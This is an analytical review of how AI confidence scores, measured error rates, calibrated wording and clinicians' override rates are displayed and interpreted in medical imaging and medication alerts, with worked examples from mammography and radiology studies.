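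The accuracy results need even more caution. The paper reports that high scores reduced accuracy by a small but significant amount, and suggests that clinicians relied on them too much. The reported fall was 1.5 percentage points for high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low scores (p = 0.675). These figures imply a standard error about 30 times smaller for high scores than for low scores, although the two are nearly equal for the other three outcomes. They would be nearly equal here too if someone had swapped either the two coefficients or the two p-values in the table. If the coefficients were swapped, high scores reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, which is a serious harm. If the p-values were swapped, the significant loss came with low scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high scores cause over-reliance, and no evidence of how large the effect is.

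The design also makes it hard to tell what caused the effects on trust and time. Everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so fatigue and practice could have contributed. Because the scores came from the model, harder images probably got lower scores, and clinicians might have slowed down on those images even without a score.

A larger study had already found that clinicians responded very little to displayed confidence. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI diagnosis, and finally with an AI diagnosis plus an explanation and an indication of the AI's confidence. In the last phase, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69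 when it was uncertain.

That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039) but tiny, and the display may not have caused most of it. In the second phase, when clinicians could not see the AI's confidence, their own confidence averaged 7.54 for the same confident predictions and 7.47 for the uncertain ones, a gap of 0.07 compared with 0.13 with the display. Trust in the AI's output was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96).

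Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanations and the confidence raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain. Clinicians also agreed with more of the AI's wrong diagnoses in this last phase (67.9% against 63.0%), but that difference was not significant either. Because the confidence always came with an explanation, the study doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to a number on its own. They may have paid attention to the explanation instead.

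### Agreement with the reader

In the melanoma study, clinicians' trust in the AI averaged 7.55 when it agreed with them and 4.8 when it did not. This difference was far larger than any effect of the AI's confidence.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had used a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

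A radiologist needs a confidence score most when she and the AI disagree. If they agree, she will usually do the same thing whatever the score. Agreement also reassures her more than it should, because both readings come from the same image and may contain the same mistake.

Only 18.5% of the radiologists surveyed thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and it makes sense to doubt a tool that often raises them. But 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, so a radiologist may go along with an output she doesn't trust.

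These answers come from a questionnaire about a tool that displayed marked images. Only 6.2% reported looking less carefully after a negative AI result, but others may have done so without noticing.

Records of actual decisions suggest that radiologists' resistance to AI can fade. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

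Greater acceptance is good only if the AI was right in the additional cases, which acceptance rates alone don't show. Some of the radiologists also rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. A display that corrects the first group's under-reliance could easily worsen the second group's over-reliance.

### Following a confidence cue that is wrong

When people respond to displayed confidence, they do so whether or not it matches the AI's correctness. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Each suggestion came with a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

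The researchers used a simulated AI, scripted to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. That 50% accuracy was much better than the roughly 26% that people achieved alone in a pilot test. On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence matched the result, so it was highly confident when right and only slightly confident when wrong. On seven the reverse was true, and on the remaining five the AI was moderately confident.

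Seeing the AI's suggestion raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched whether the suggestion was correct, and by only 2 points when it didn't. High confidence in a wrong suggestion led more people to abandon a correct answer. The paper reports an odds ratio for this mistake of 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. Low confidence in a correct suggestion led people to keep their own wrong answers. The odds ratio for that mistake was 5.96 when the AI was slightly confident and 0.53 when it was highly confident.

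Fregosi and colleagues apply the word "calibrated" to single outputs, using it for the matching cases. But when a calibrated system gives a score of 92%, its output is still wrong 8% of the time, and they would call the AI miscalibrated in each of those cases. The 18-point difference therefore compares cases from one system where the score happened to match the outcome with cases where it did not, and a hospital cannot buy a system that produces only matching cases.

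More worryingly, people readily followed a cue that was almost worthless. It pointed the right way on eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, hardly better than chance. The researchers had not told participants how far to rely on it. Clinicians are in a similar position if their hospital displays a score without checking whether it separates right from wrong outputs.

The study had no condition without displayed confidence, so it can't establish whether people would have done better without it. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the matching puzzles may have differed from the others in difficulty.

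### Calibrated confidence that misleads one reader

A score can mislead even when it is calibrated, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved, and an example with numbers shows how. Suppose an AI has labelled 2,000 prostate scans "no disease", half with 98% confidence and half with 92%. A radiologist finds some of them suspicious:

| How the scan looks to the radiologist | Cancers among scans scored 98% | Cancers among scans scored 92% |
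|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 15 of 50 (30%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Clean | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| All scans | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The bottom row shows that both scores are perfectly calibrated. The radiologist's judgement is also informative, since 12.4% of the scans she finds suspicious show cancer, compared with 3.9% of those that look clean to her. Yet among the scans she finds suspicious, those with the higher score are nearly four times as likely to show cancer as those with the lower score.

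This could happen if the model gives 98% to scans with a kind of tumour that it misses but the radiologist spots easily. On the scans scored 92%, the score already accounts for the dark areas the radiologist sees, so her suspicion adds no information.

A clinician who orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 10% should override the AI on the suspicious scans scored 98% and accept its answer on those scored 92%. Hardly anyone would do that, because it means trusting the AI less when it is more confident. If she trusts higher scores at least as much as lower ones, her best option is to override the AI on all 250 suspicious scans, which leads to 219 unnecessary biopsies. Overriding it only on the 50 scans scored 98% would lead to 35 unnecessary biopsies and 16 missed cancers. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies, the total harm equals that of 179 unnecessary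 biopsies, 40 fewer than if she overrides the AI on every suspicious scan.

Under human-aligned calibration, a higher score never means a higher risk among scans that look equally suspicious to the radiologist. Calibrating separately for suspicious and clean scans would turn the 98% on a suspicious scan into 70% and leave the 92% unchanged. She could then safely put more trust in higher scores.

This might also help with the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found. A number calibrated this way already includes the radiologist's own reading, so she would no longer have to work out how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's. But she would have to accept the adjusted number as it stands. If she treated it as more outside evidence and gave it a quarter of its proper weight, she would lose most of the benefit.

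### Where a displayed number helped

Displaying a system's confidence has helped people in some other settings. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots were less likely to follow an automated system blindly if they could see continually updated confidence information. Fregosi and colleagues report that participants in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* were more willing to trust an AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Both responses are sensible if the score separates right outputs from wrong ones.

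The evidence that clinicians benefit is narrower. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing the AI's probability helped radiologists when it was close to zero and when they were unsure themselves. That could be valuable where most scans are normal and a radiologist is hesitating over a faint shadow. But even when the probability was close to zero, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who could see its prediction.

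The breast ultrasound experiment suggests that confidence scores could also prompt clinicians to slow down. Spending extra time on low-scored images is useful only if the AI is wrong more often on those images, and it doesn't help catch errors made with high confidence. A model that reports 95% confidence on nearly every image, as MedGemma did on tissue patches, would almost never prompt a clinician to take a second look.

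In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones, according to Agarwal and colleagues. They cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a replication with radiologists, for evidence that people with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This is plausible because radiologists need to know how often they are wrong to decide how much weight to give the AI. Hospitals might therefore make confidence scores more useful by first showing radiologists their own error rates, although this would need a separate test.

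Some researchers have considered exaggerating the AI's confidence to offset the low weight people give it. Fregosi and colleagues cite a finding by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that an AI that appeared more confident than it was could sometimes make its users more accurate. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, however, the exaggeration would have to be extreme. When the AI's true estimate is 1% and the average risk is 10%, the display would have to read about 0.001% to shift a radiologist's estimate as much as the true figure should. The radiologist would also see 0.001% in cases where the AI estimated 1% but had missed something.

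## Replacing the score with measured error rates and defined words

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were poor at judging how far an AI's estimate should change their own. A hospital can help by counting how often past outputs with the same score were wrong and showing that rate beside the new output. The rate comes from patients with known outcomes, so it has a clear meaning even when the score is an arbitrary severity rating.

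Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates with every score, the false discovery rate (FDR) for positive results and the false omission rate (FOR) for negative ones. A severity score has many possible cut-offs, and each cut-off has its own FDR, which applies if scores at or above it count as positive, and its own FOR, which applies if scores below it count as negative.

### Calculating the rates

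A later paper from the same group supplies enough data for a worked example. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source model called Mirai on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US centre. They counted a mammogram as positive if the woman had a confirmed diagnosis of breast cancer within 12 months, which was true of 864 (0.76%). A cut-off at a Mirai score of 0.20 divides the mammograms like this:

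| Mirai score | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | 641 | 28,368 | 29,009 |
| 0.20 or below | 223 | 84,997 | 85,220 |

The FDR is 28,368 / 29,009, or 97.8%. The FOR is 223 / 85,220, or 0.26%.

It is easy to calculate these rates with the wrong denominator. The 2025 commentary correctly defines the FDR as 1 minus the positive predictive value, but then describes it as the rate at which a given score or higher "is applied to a normal examination". Taken literally, that is the false positive rate, the share of women without cancer who score above 0.20, which is 28,368 / 113,365, or 25%. The commentary's description of the FOR similarly fits the false negative rate, which is 223 / 864, or 26%. A programmer who followed these descriptions would display an FDR of 25% instead of 97.8% and an FOR of 26% instead of 0.26%.

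With a few additions to the commentary's outline, the procedure is:

1. Run the software on consecutive past cases, under the same conditions as for a calibration check, and record the scores.
2. Find out which patients had the disease, using the same follow-up period for everyone.
3. Count the four groups in the table above at every possible cut-off, and calculate the FDR and FOR with their margins of error.
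4. Show the rates beside each new score, with the number of past cases behind them. Repeat the calculation after a software update or a change in the patients.

Bernstein and colleagues advise against taking error rates from the vendor. A hospital could combine the vendor's sensitivity and specificity with its own disease prevalence, but sensitivity and specificity may also differ for local patients.

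The definition of a missed disease can change the FOR severalfold. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested Vara, a commercial product, on Norwegian data. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores included 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and another 625 that were diagnosed between screening rounds, within 24 months. Counting only the first group gives a FOR of 0.015%, and counting both gives 0.10%. Some of the 625 tumours may have grown after the scan, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the correct one. The display should state the follow-up period.

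When the disease is rare, a hospital also needs a large sample to estimate the FOR precisely. With 10,000 mammograms and Mirai's results, it would expect about 20 cancers at or below the 0.20 cut-off. Its estimate of the FOR would be about 0.27%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 0.41%.

### The effect of prevalence

Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *A universal translator for AI scores*, applied the method to 130,712 screening mammograms, of which 907 were positive and 129,805 negative. They calculated both rates across the range of an open-source AI's scores:

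| Cut-off | FDR | FOR |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the scores | 99.27% | 0.03% |
| High end of the scores | 60.98% | 0.65% |

Only 0.69% of all these mammograms were positive for cancer. This prevalence largely determines two of the four figures, so those two give the radiologist little information about the AI. At the lowest cut-off, nearly every mammogram counts as positive, so the FDR must be close to the share of mammograms without cancer, 99.31%. At the highest cut-off, nearly every mammogram counts as negative, so the FOR must be close to the prevalence.

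The other two are informative. Below the lowest cut-off, about one mammogram in 3,300 was positive, compared with one in 144 overall. Above the highest cut-off, 39% were positive, 56 times the overall rate. However, a radiologist who sees "FDR 61%" may conclude that the AI is usually wrong and dismiss the most suspicious mammograms. "39 in 100 had cancer" gives the same information and is probably harder to misread, although that would need testing.

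For any cut-off, the rates depend on the prevalence π as follows:

FDR = (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − π) + sensitivity × π]

FOR = (1 − sensitivity) × π / [(1 − sensitivity) × π + specificity × (1 − π)]

At the 0.20 cut-off, Mirai had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%. If these stayed the same in groups with more disease, the error rates would still change greatly:

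| Prevalence | FDR | FOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76% | 97.8% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 75.3% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 44.1% | 12.9% |

A hospital therefore can't use rates from a screening programme in a clinic for women with symptoms. Research samples cause the same problem, because researchers often add cancer cases to them. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 13,896 examinations, 1,254 of them (9%) with cancer. Of the 2,155 examinations that received the AI's top score of 10, 1,002 had cancer, so the false discovery rate (FDR) for that score was 53.5%. In ordinary Norwegian screening, where Hovda and colleagues found cancer in 0.77% of examinations, the same AI performance would give an FDR of about 94%.

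### A rate for the patient's own score

Even with the right prevalence, the proposed FDR doesn't describe a patient whose score is exactly at the cut-off. The rate for "this score or higher" also includes patients with much more suspicious scores, so it makes a false alarm look less likely than it is. Suppose 1,000 past cases scored 6 or higher on a ten-point scale:

| AI score | Past cases | With disease | Without disease |
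|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 15 (3%) | 97% |
| 7 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 90% |
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 62.5% |
| All cases scored 6 or higher | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 88% |

Suppose a new patient scores 6. The display would show an FDR of 88%, which implies a 12% risk of disease, so a clinician who orders a biopsy when the risk is at least 10% would order one. But only 3% of past patients with a score of 6 had the disease, so she should not order one.

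The Mirai data show the same effect. The 2026 paper gives running totals at each cut-off, and subtracting one total from the next gives the rate within a band of scores:

| Mirai score | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancer rate in this band | Cancer rate in this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 41,127 | 49 | 0.12% | 0.76% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 44,093 | 174 | 0.39% | 1.1% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 10,859 | 92 | 0.85% | 2.2% |
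| 0.30 to 0.50 | 11,427 | 160 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 5,474 | 180 | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Above 0.70 | 1,249 | 209 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

To a radiologist who sees the FDR of 97.8%, a score just above 0.20 looks like a 2.2% risk, nearly three times the average of 0.76%. But the rate for scores from 0.20 to 0.30 was only 0.85%, close to the average.

Vara's scores follow the same pattern in the Norwegian data. Among the 10% of examinations with the highest scores, 6.1% had cancer, but most of those cancers were in the top 3%. The rate among the other 7% was 1.4%.

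The FOR, by contrast, understates the risk just below the cut-off because it averages over patients with much lower scores. At a cut-off of 0.20, the FOR was 0.26%, but 0.46% of the mammograms that scored between 0.15 and 0.20 were from patients with cancer.

A band that is too narrow contains too few cancers to give a precise rate. The 1,321 mammograms scored between 0.20 and 0.21 included nine cancers, a rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.3%. The band from 0.20 to 0.30 gives a more precise estimate but treats a score of 0.21 like one of 0.29. A hospital could choose the narrowest bands whose margins of error fall entirely above or below the clinician's threshold for acting.

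Threshold rates are still the right ones for a decision that applies to everyone on one side of a cut-off. In the 2026 paper, Bernstein and colleagues use them to ask which mammograms a hospital could leave to the AI. If radiologists stopped reading mammograms that scored 0.20 or below, they would read 75% fewer, and the unread ones would include 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of these in ordinary practice, so the change would lose 141 that they had caught. Radiologists could offset some of this loss if having fewer mammograms to read helped them find cancers they would otherwise have missed. How many they would find is unknown, and the paper models a range of assumptions.

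### Whether error rates help clinicians

In their 2025 commentary, Bernstein and colleagues hypothesise that radiologists who see the FDR and FOR beside a score will agree more with one another and with their own earlier readings. They also expect better diagnoses, mainly through fewer false alarms.

In their proposed test, every radiologist would read the same images twice, about 30 days apart to reduce the effect of memory. Each radiologist would see scores alone in one session and scores with error rates in the other, with the order varied between readers. No group appears to have published such a test yet, and the 2026 paper is a simulation on past data. Adding a third condition that showed the rate for the patient's own band would make the test more useful, since threshold rates could mislead readers as described above.

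The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of feedback on overall performance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight practising radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first experiment, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change the diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone reached 69.3%. When the AI disagreed with them, the radiologists changed their diagnosis only about a fifth of the time.

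At least 30 days later, the radiologists each saw a page of personal results. It gave the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the AI, of the radiologist alone and of the radiologist with AI. It also showed how often the radiologist had changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer, and how many of those changes were right. After answering a question to show they had read the page, the radiologists diagnosed 100 cases, half of them from the first experiment. This time they saw the AI's answer from the start.

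The feedback made no significant difference to performance. On the 50 shared cases, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% in the first experiment and 64.7% in the second, and the AI's was 70.0%. They agreed with the AI in 78.4% of all cases in the second experiment, up slightly from 75.5% in the first. When they overruled it in the second experiment, they were right only 35.3% of the time. The AI was wrong in 24% of all cases in that experiment, so the radiologists had some ability to find its errors. That ability was usually too limited to justify overruling the AI, unless a missed cancer was much worse than a false alarm.

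This is weak evidence against the proposal to show error rates. The study had only eight readers, and the researchers introduced the feedback and the earlier display of the AI's answer together, so the two could have had opposite effects. The AI also gave a plain yes or no, so a radiologist could learn from its overall accuracy to rely on it more, but not in which cases.

The feedback also left out the false omission rate (FOR), which the clinician needs after a negative result. The AI missed cancer in 4 of its 37 negative results in the first experiment (10.8%) and in 4 of 52 in the second (7.7%). With a biopsy threshold of 10%, she would biopsy after a negative result at the first rate but not at the second. Four misses in each experiment are far too few to show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

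### Why "likely" is ambiguous

Many clinicians would rather read a phrase than a rate such as 0.85%, and radiologists already write phrases like "likely pneumonia" in their reports. But a phrase can cover a range of probabilities, and readers differ on what that range is. If one doctor takes "likely" to mean about 60% and another about 85%, they may treat the same patient differently after reading the same report.

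*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check phrases such as "maybe" against outcomes. The researchers represent each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, using a survey of how radiologists understand it. "Maybe", for instance, could be a curve that peaks at 50% and falls away on both sides. When they measure calibration, they count a report that uses the phrase partly towards each probability in its range. They can then draw a reliability diagram for a radiologist's words, as an auditor would for a model's numbers.

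The team applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital, treating the CT report as the correct answer because CT shows more detail. The radiologists tended to understate the probability when they used doubtful phrases such as "possibly" and to overstate it when they used confident ones such as "likely". Their calibration also varied with the disease, and they were generally underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also favoured different words.

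To correct this, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the calibration error would change if a radiologist replaced one phrase with another. An optimisation method then selects the replacements that reduce the error most, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases. For oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), the recommendation was to use "may" in place of "present" and "likely", and for atelectasis, to use "may" in place of "absent". (One figure caption lists "present" as the replaced word for atelectasis, but only replacing "absent" would correct underconfidence.) These changes improved calibration on the half of the reports set aside for testing.

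The oedema example also shows a drawback, because if "present" and "likely" both become "may", a reader can no longer tell the radiologist's firmest findings from the less certain ones. A model that gives every case the same well-calibrated confidence has the same problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between calibration and informative wording, and they have not tested whether radiologists would accept the suggestions or could change their habits. The CT reports themselves contain uncertain phrases. Patients who have both scans may differ from those who have only an X-ray, so the measured rates might not hold for the X-ray-only group.

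A hospital has more control over an AI's words than over a radiologist's, because software can be set to use a phrase based on a measured rate. The hospital should not leave the wording to a language model. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76.2% of legal questions correctly but only 6.3% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its reasoning scored almost the same for decisiveness on both, at 0.67 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts designed to make the wording match the model's internal confidence mostly failed. The study covers only open-weight models, and none of the tasks was clinical.

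Wang and colleagues had more success with three leading commercial models from 2024. On general science questions, all three had lower calibration errors when they chose from a fixed list of 12 phrases than when they gave a probability. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.07 with phrases and 0.18 with probabilities. But rescaling the probabilities afterwards removed much of the difference, so measuring and correcting the output matters more than choosing between words and numbers.

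Fixed categories can also mislead if they are presented without rates. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a mammography AI with "intermediate" and "elevated" risk categories. The elevated category held 14.0% of the examinations and 74.4% of the cancers, and the two categories together held 41.8% and 94.0%. The intermediate category therefore held 27.8% of the examinations but only 19.6% of the cancers. Cancer was about 30% less common in that category than among all the women screened, which few women or doctors would guess from the label "intermediate risk".

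### A sample vocabulary

A calibration vocabulary avoids this by tying each statement to a measured rate. The sample below has four statements based on the Mirai data. The 2026 paper also records whether radiologists recalled each woman for more tests or cleared her, so the table can show how the risk changes once a radiologist has read the mammogram. Each cell gives the number of women with a cancer diagnosis within 12 months.

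| Statement and score | All women | Women recalled | Women cleared | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well below average risk" (up to 0.05) | 49 of 41,127 (0.12%) | 30 of 2,474 (1.2%) | 19 of 38,653 (0.05%) | Before recalling, ask a colleague to look |
| "Below average risk" (0.05 to 0.30) | 266 of 54,952 (0.48%) | 175 of 4,553 (3.8%) | 91 of 50,399 (0.18%) | Follow your own reading |
| "Above average risk" (0.30 to 0.70) | 340 of 16,901 (2.0%) | 307 of 2,426 (12.7%) | 33 of 14,475 (0.23%) | Before clearing, compare with earlier mammograms |
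| "Far above average risk" (above 0.70) | 209 of 1,249 (16.7%) | 204 of 439 (46.5%) | 5 of 810 (0.62%) | Before clearing, consider a second reading |

The statements compare the woman's risk with the average because absolute words work badly for a rare disease. Even in the top group, "likely cancer" would be wrong, because five out of six women did not have cancer.

The two middle columns matter because the overall rate can mislead a radiologist who has already looked at the image. If she sees nothing wrong on a mammogram that scored above 0.70, she may still recall the woman just because the display shows 16.7%. But among the high-scoring women whom radiologists had cleared, the rate was 0.62%, slightly below the average for all women before anyone had read their mammograms. Conversely, when radiologists found something suspicious on a mammogram with a very low score, the risk was 1.2%,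 ten times the 0.12% that the display would show for the score alone.

Showing the rate that matches the radiologist's own reading would spare her from combining her evidence with the AI's, but she would have to record a provisional decision first. The rate also helps her judge how much the suggested actions could achieve. A second reading of all 810 cleared mammograms in the top group would catch at most five of the known cancers, or one for every 162 readings. At best, that would roughly match the first readings, in which radiologists caught one cancer for every 160 mammograms.

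These statements are illustrative, and another hospital could not simply copy them. The data come from one centre, and the cut-offs are arbitrary. The rates for cleared women are probably too low, since some cancers would have taken more than 12 months to appear. The radiologists also made their decisions without AI triage. Once they see the statements, they will recall different women, and the hospital will have to measure the rates again.

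Someone also has to set the cutoffs between one statement and the next. Clinicians seem unwilling to leave such decisions to vendors. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 US prescribers in which only 5.3% wanted the AI company to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence level below which an AI must refer a case to a clinician.

### Competing options and abstention

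When an AI is uncertain, a single rate or phrase may be the wrong display, and the best alternative depends on the cause of the uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues asked the same prescribers to imagine an AI that prescribes drugs by itself but refers a case to them because its confidence is low. In one scenario, several drugs were medically defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, the AI's training data included few patients like this one. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

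The prescribers could choose the AI's decision with or without a low-confidence warning, a summary of the competing drugs with a confidence value for each, or the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. Most chose one of the last two:

| Preferred display | Several drugs defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
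| Clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift towards abstention was large and statistically significant, but fewer than half of the prescribers chose abstention even in the second scenario. More than a third still wanted competing options with confidence values, although those values have little basis when the model's training data include few similar patients. Listing the options without confidence values might be a compromise, but the survey did not offer that choice.

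The answers are stated preferences, and the prescribers may not make better decisions with the display they prefer. Most worked in one university hospital system, and only three were radiologists. They also strongly opposed the kind of system in the scenarios. Only 23.5% supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval, even for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions.

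Measured rates can distinguish the two situations if the display includes the number of past cases. If 300 of 2,000 similar patients had the disease, the risk is close to 15%, and any remaining doubt is about what to do at that level of risk. If 3 of 20 had it, the rate is also 15%, but the true risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The software could then withhold the rate and show a message that there are too few comparable patients. This approach works only for differences that the hospital has recorded, such as age or scanner type. A patient with an unrecorded rare condition would get the standard rate, and the clinician would have to notice that it doesn't apply.

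## Using the record of past overrides

A past override rate can sometimes reflect problems that a measured error rate leaves out, because clinicians may have noticed them and rejected the output. The display might show "radiologists rejected 3 in 10 flags like this one" beside a new positive result (a flag).

A radiologist can act on the override rate without knowing anything about calibration. If colleagues often rejected similar flags, she has a reason to look for what led them to do so before she accepts this one. The rate is also quick to collect. It can take 12 months or more of follow-up to find out whether a mammogram result was wrong, but the hospital knows as soon as the radiologist signs the report whether she rejected it. But the rate measures clinicians' decisions, which may have been wrong.

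### Calculating the rate

The hospital calculates the override rate by dividing the number of overridden outputs by the number of comparable outputs, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The software warned doctors about problems such as doses and kidney function, and they could continue without responding. According to the order log, doctors overrode 200 alerts (52%) by leaving the order unchanged. But the researchers found from patients' records that many doctors had withdrawn an order and then prescribed the same thing again. Counting an identical order within 48 hours as an override raised the total to 355 (93%).

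Neither figure is the hospital's overall rate, because the researchers picked alerts that doctors often overrode and sampled similar numbers of logged overrides and non-overrides. Still, the log missed at least 155 overrides. It also didn't help identify which alerts mattered, since 7.0% of the alerts logged as overridden were clinically relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others.

If imaging software has no accept or reject button, the hospital has to compare the AI output with the signed report to identify overrides. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis did this in their study of pulmonary embolism, using language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each report. Under this method, a report that disagrees with the AI's alert counts as an override even if the radiologist never looked at the alert.

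The hospital also has to decide which past cases are comparable. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology. The patient's history mattered even more. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and 4% for those who had not, so hardly any patient belonged to a group with a rate near the overall 37%.

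Comparable cases should also have had the same kind of display. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped a prescription 96.9% of the time, its warnings 54.2% and its reminders 1.0%. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole gap. But a rate that pooled all three levels would reflect the hospital's settings more than whether the alerts were right.

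The method of averaging can change the override rate. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 1.8% of the scans that the AI marked negative. The average of the radiologists' individual rates is 2.8%, because those who read few scans disagreed with the AI more often.

An override rate calculated over a short period is imprecise, but a longer period can mix old habits with new. If radiologists rejected 12 of the last 100 flags, the underlying rate could be from 7% to 20%. With 120 rejections out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 10% and 14%. But if the rate was 30% last year and 12% this year, with equal numbers of flags, the two-year average of 21% doesn't describe either year. The hospital should start a new count after a software update or a change in the display.

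### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Clinicians override some wrong outputs and some correct ones. If e is the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that clinicians catch and f the share of its correct outputs that they reject, then:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Different combinations of e, h and f can give the same result. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 flags:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
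|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 70 | 110 |
| Correct flags rejected | 50 | 10 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Rejections that were right | 58% | 92% |
| Accepted flags that were wrong | 30 of 880 (3.4%) | 90 of 880 (10.2%) |

A radiologist would see "colleagues rejected 12%" at both hospitals, even though the next flag she sees is twice as likely to be wrong at Hospital B. The radiologists there rarely reject a correct flag, but they accept three times as many wrong ones.

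The override rate equals the error rate only when clinicians reject as many correct outputs as they accept wrong ones. The two rates nearly matched in Seoul, where reviewers judged 354 of the 382 alerts irrelevant (92.7%) and doctors overrode 355 (92.9%). The doctors overrode 340 of the irrelevant alerts and 15 of the 28 relevant ones. So a display showing that doctors overrode 93% of such alerts would have given a good estimate of how often the alerts were wrong, even though doctors were dismissing more than half of the alerts they should have heeded.

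These counts are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for whether the alerts were relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

### Judging the overrides of medication alerts

Most of the evidence on whether overrides are justified comes from medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. Where reviewers judged the overrides, they considered 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For drug interaction alerts alone, the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

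One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert for outpatients. Four of them show how little the override rate reveals about its own merits:

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

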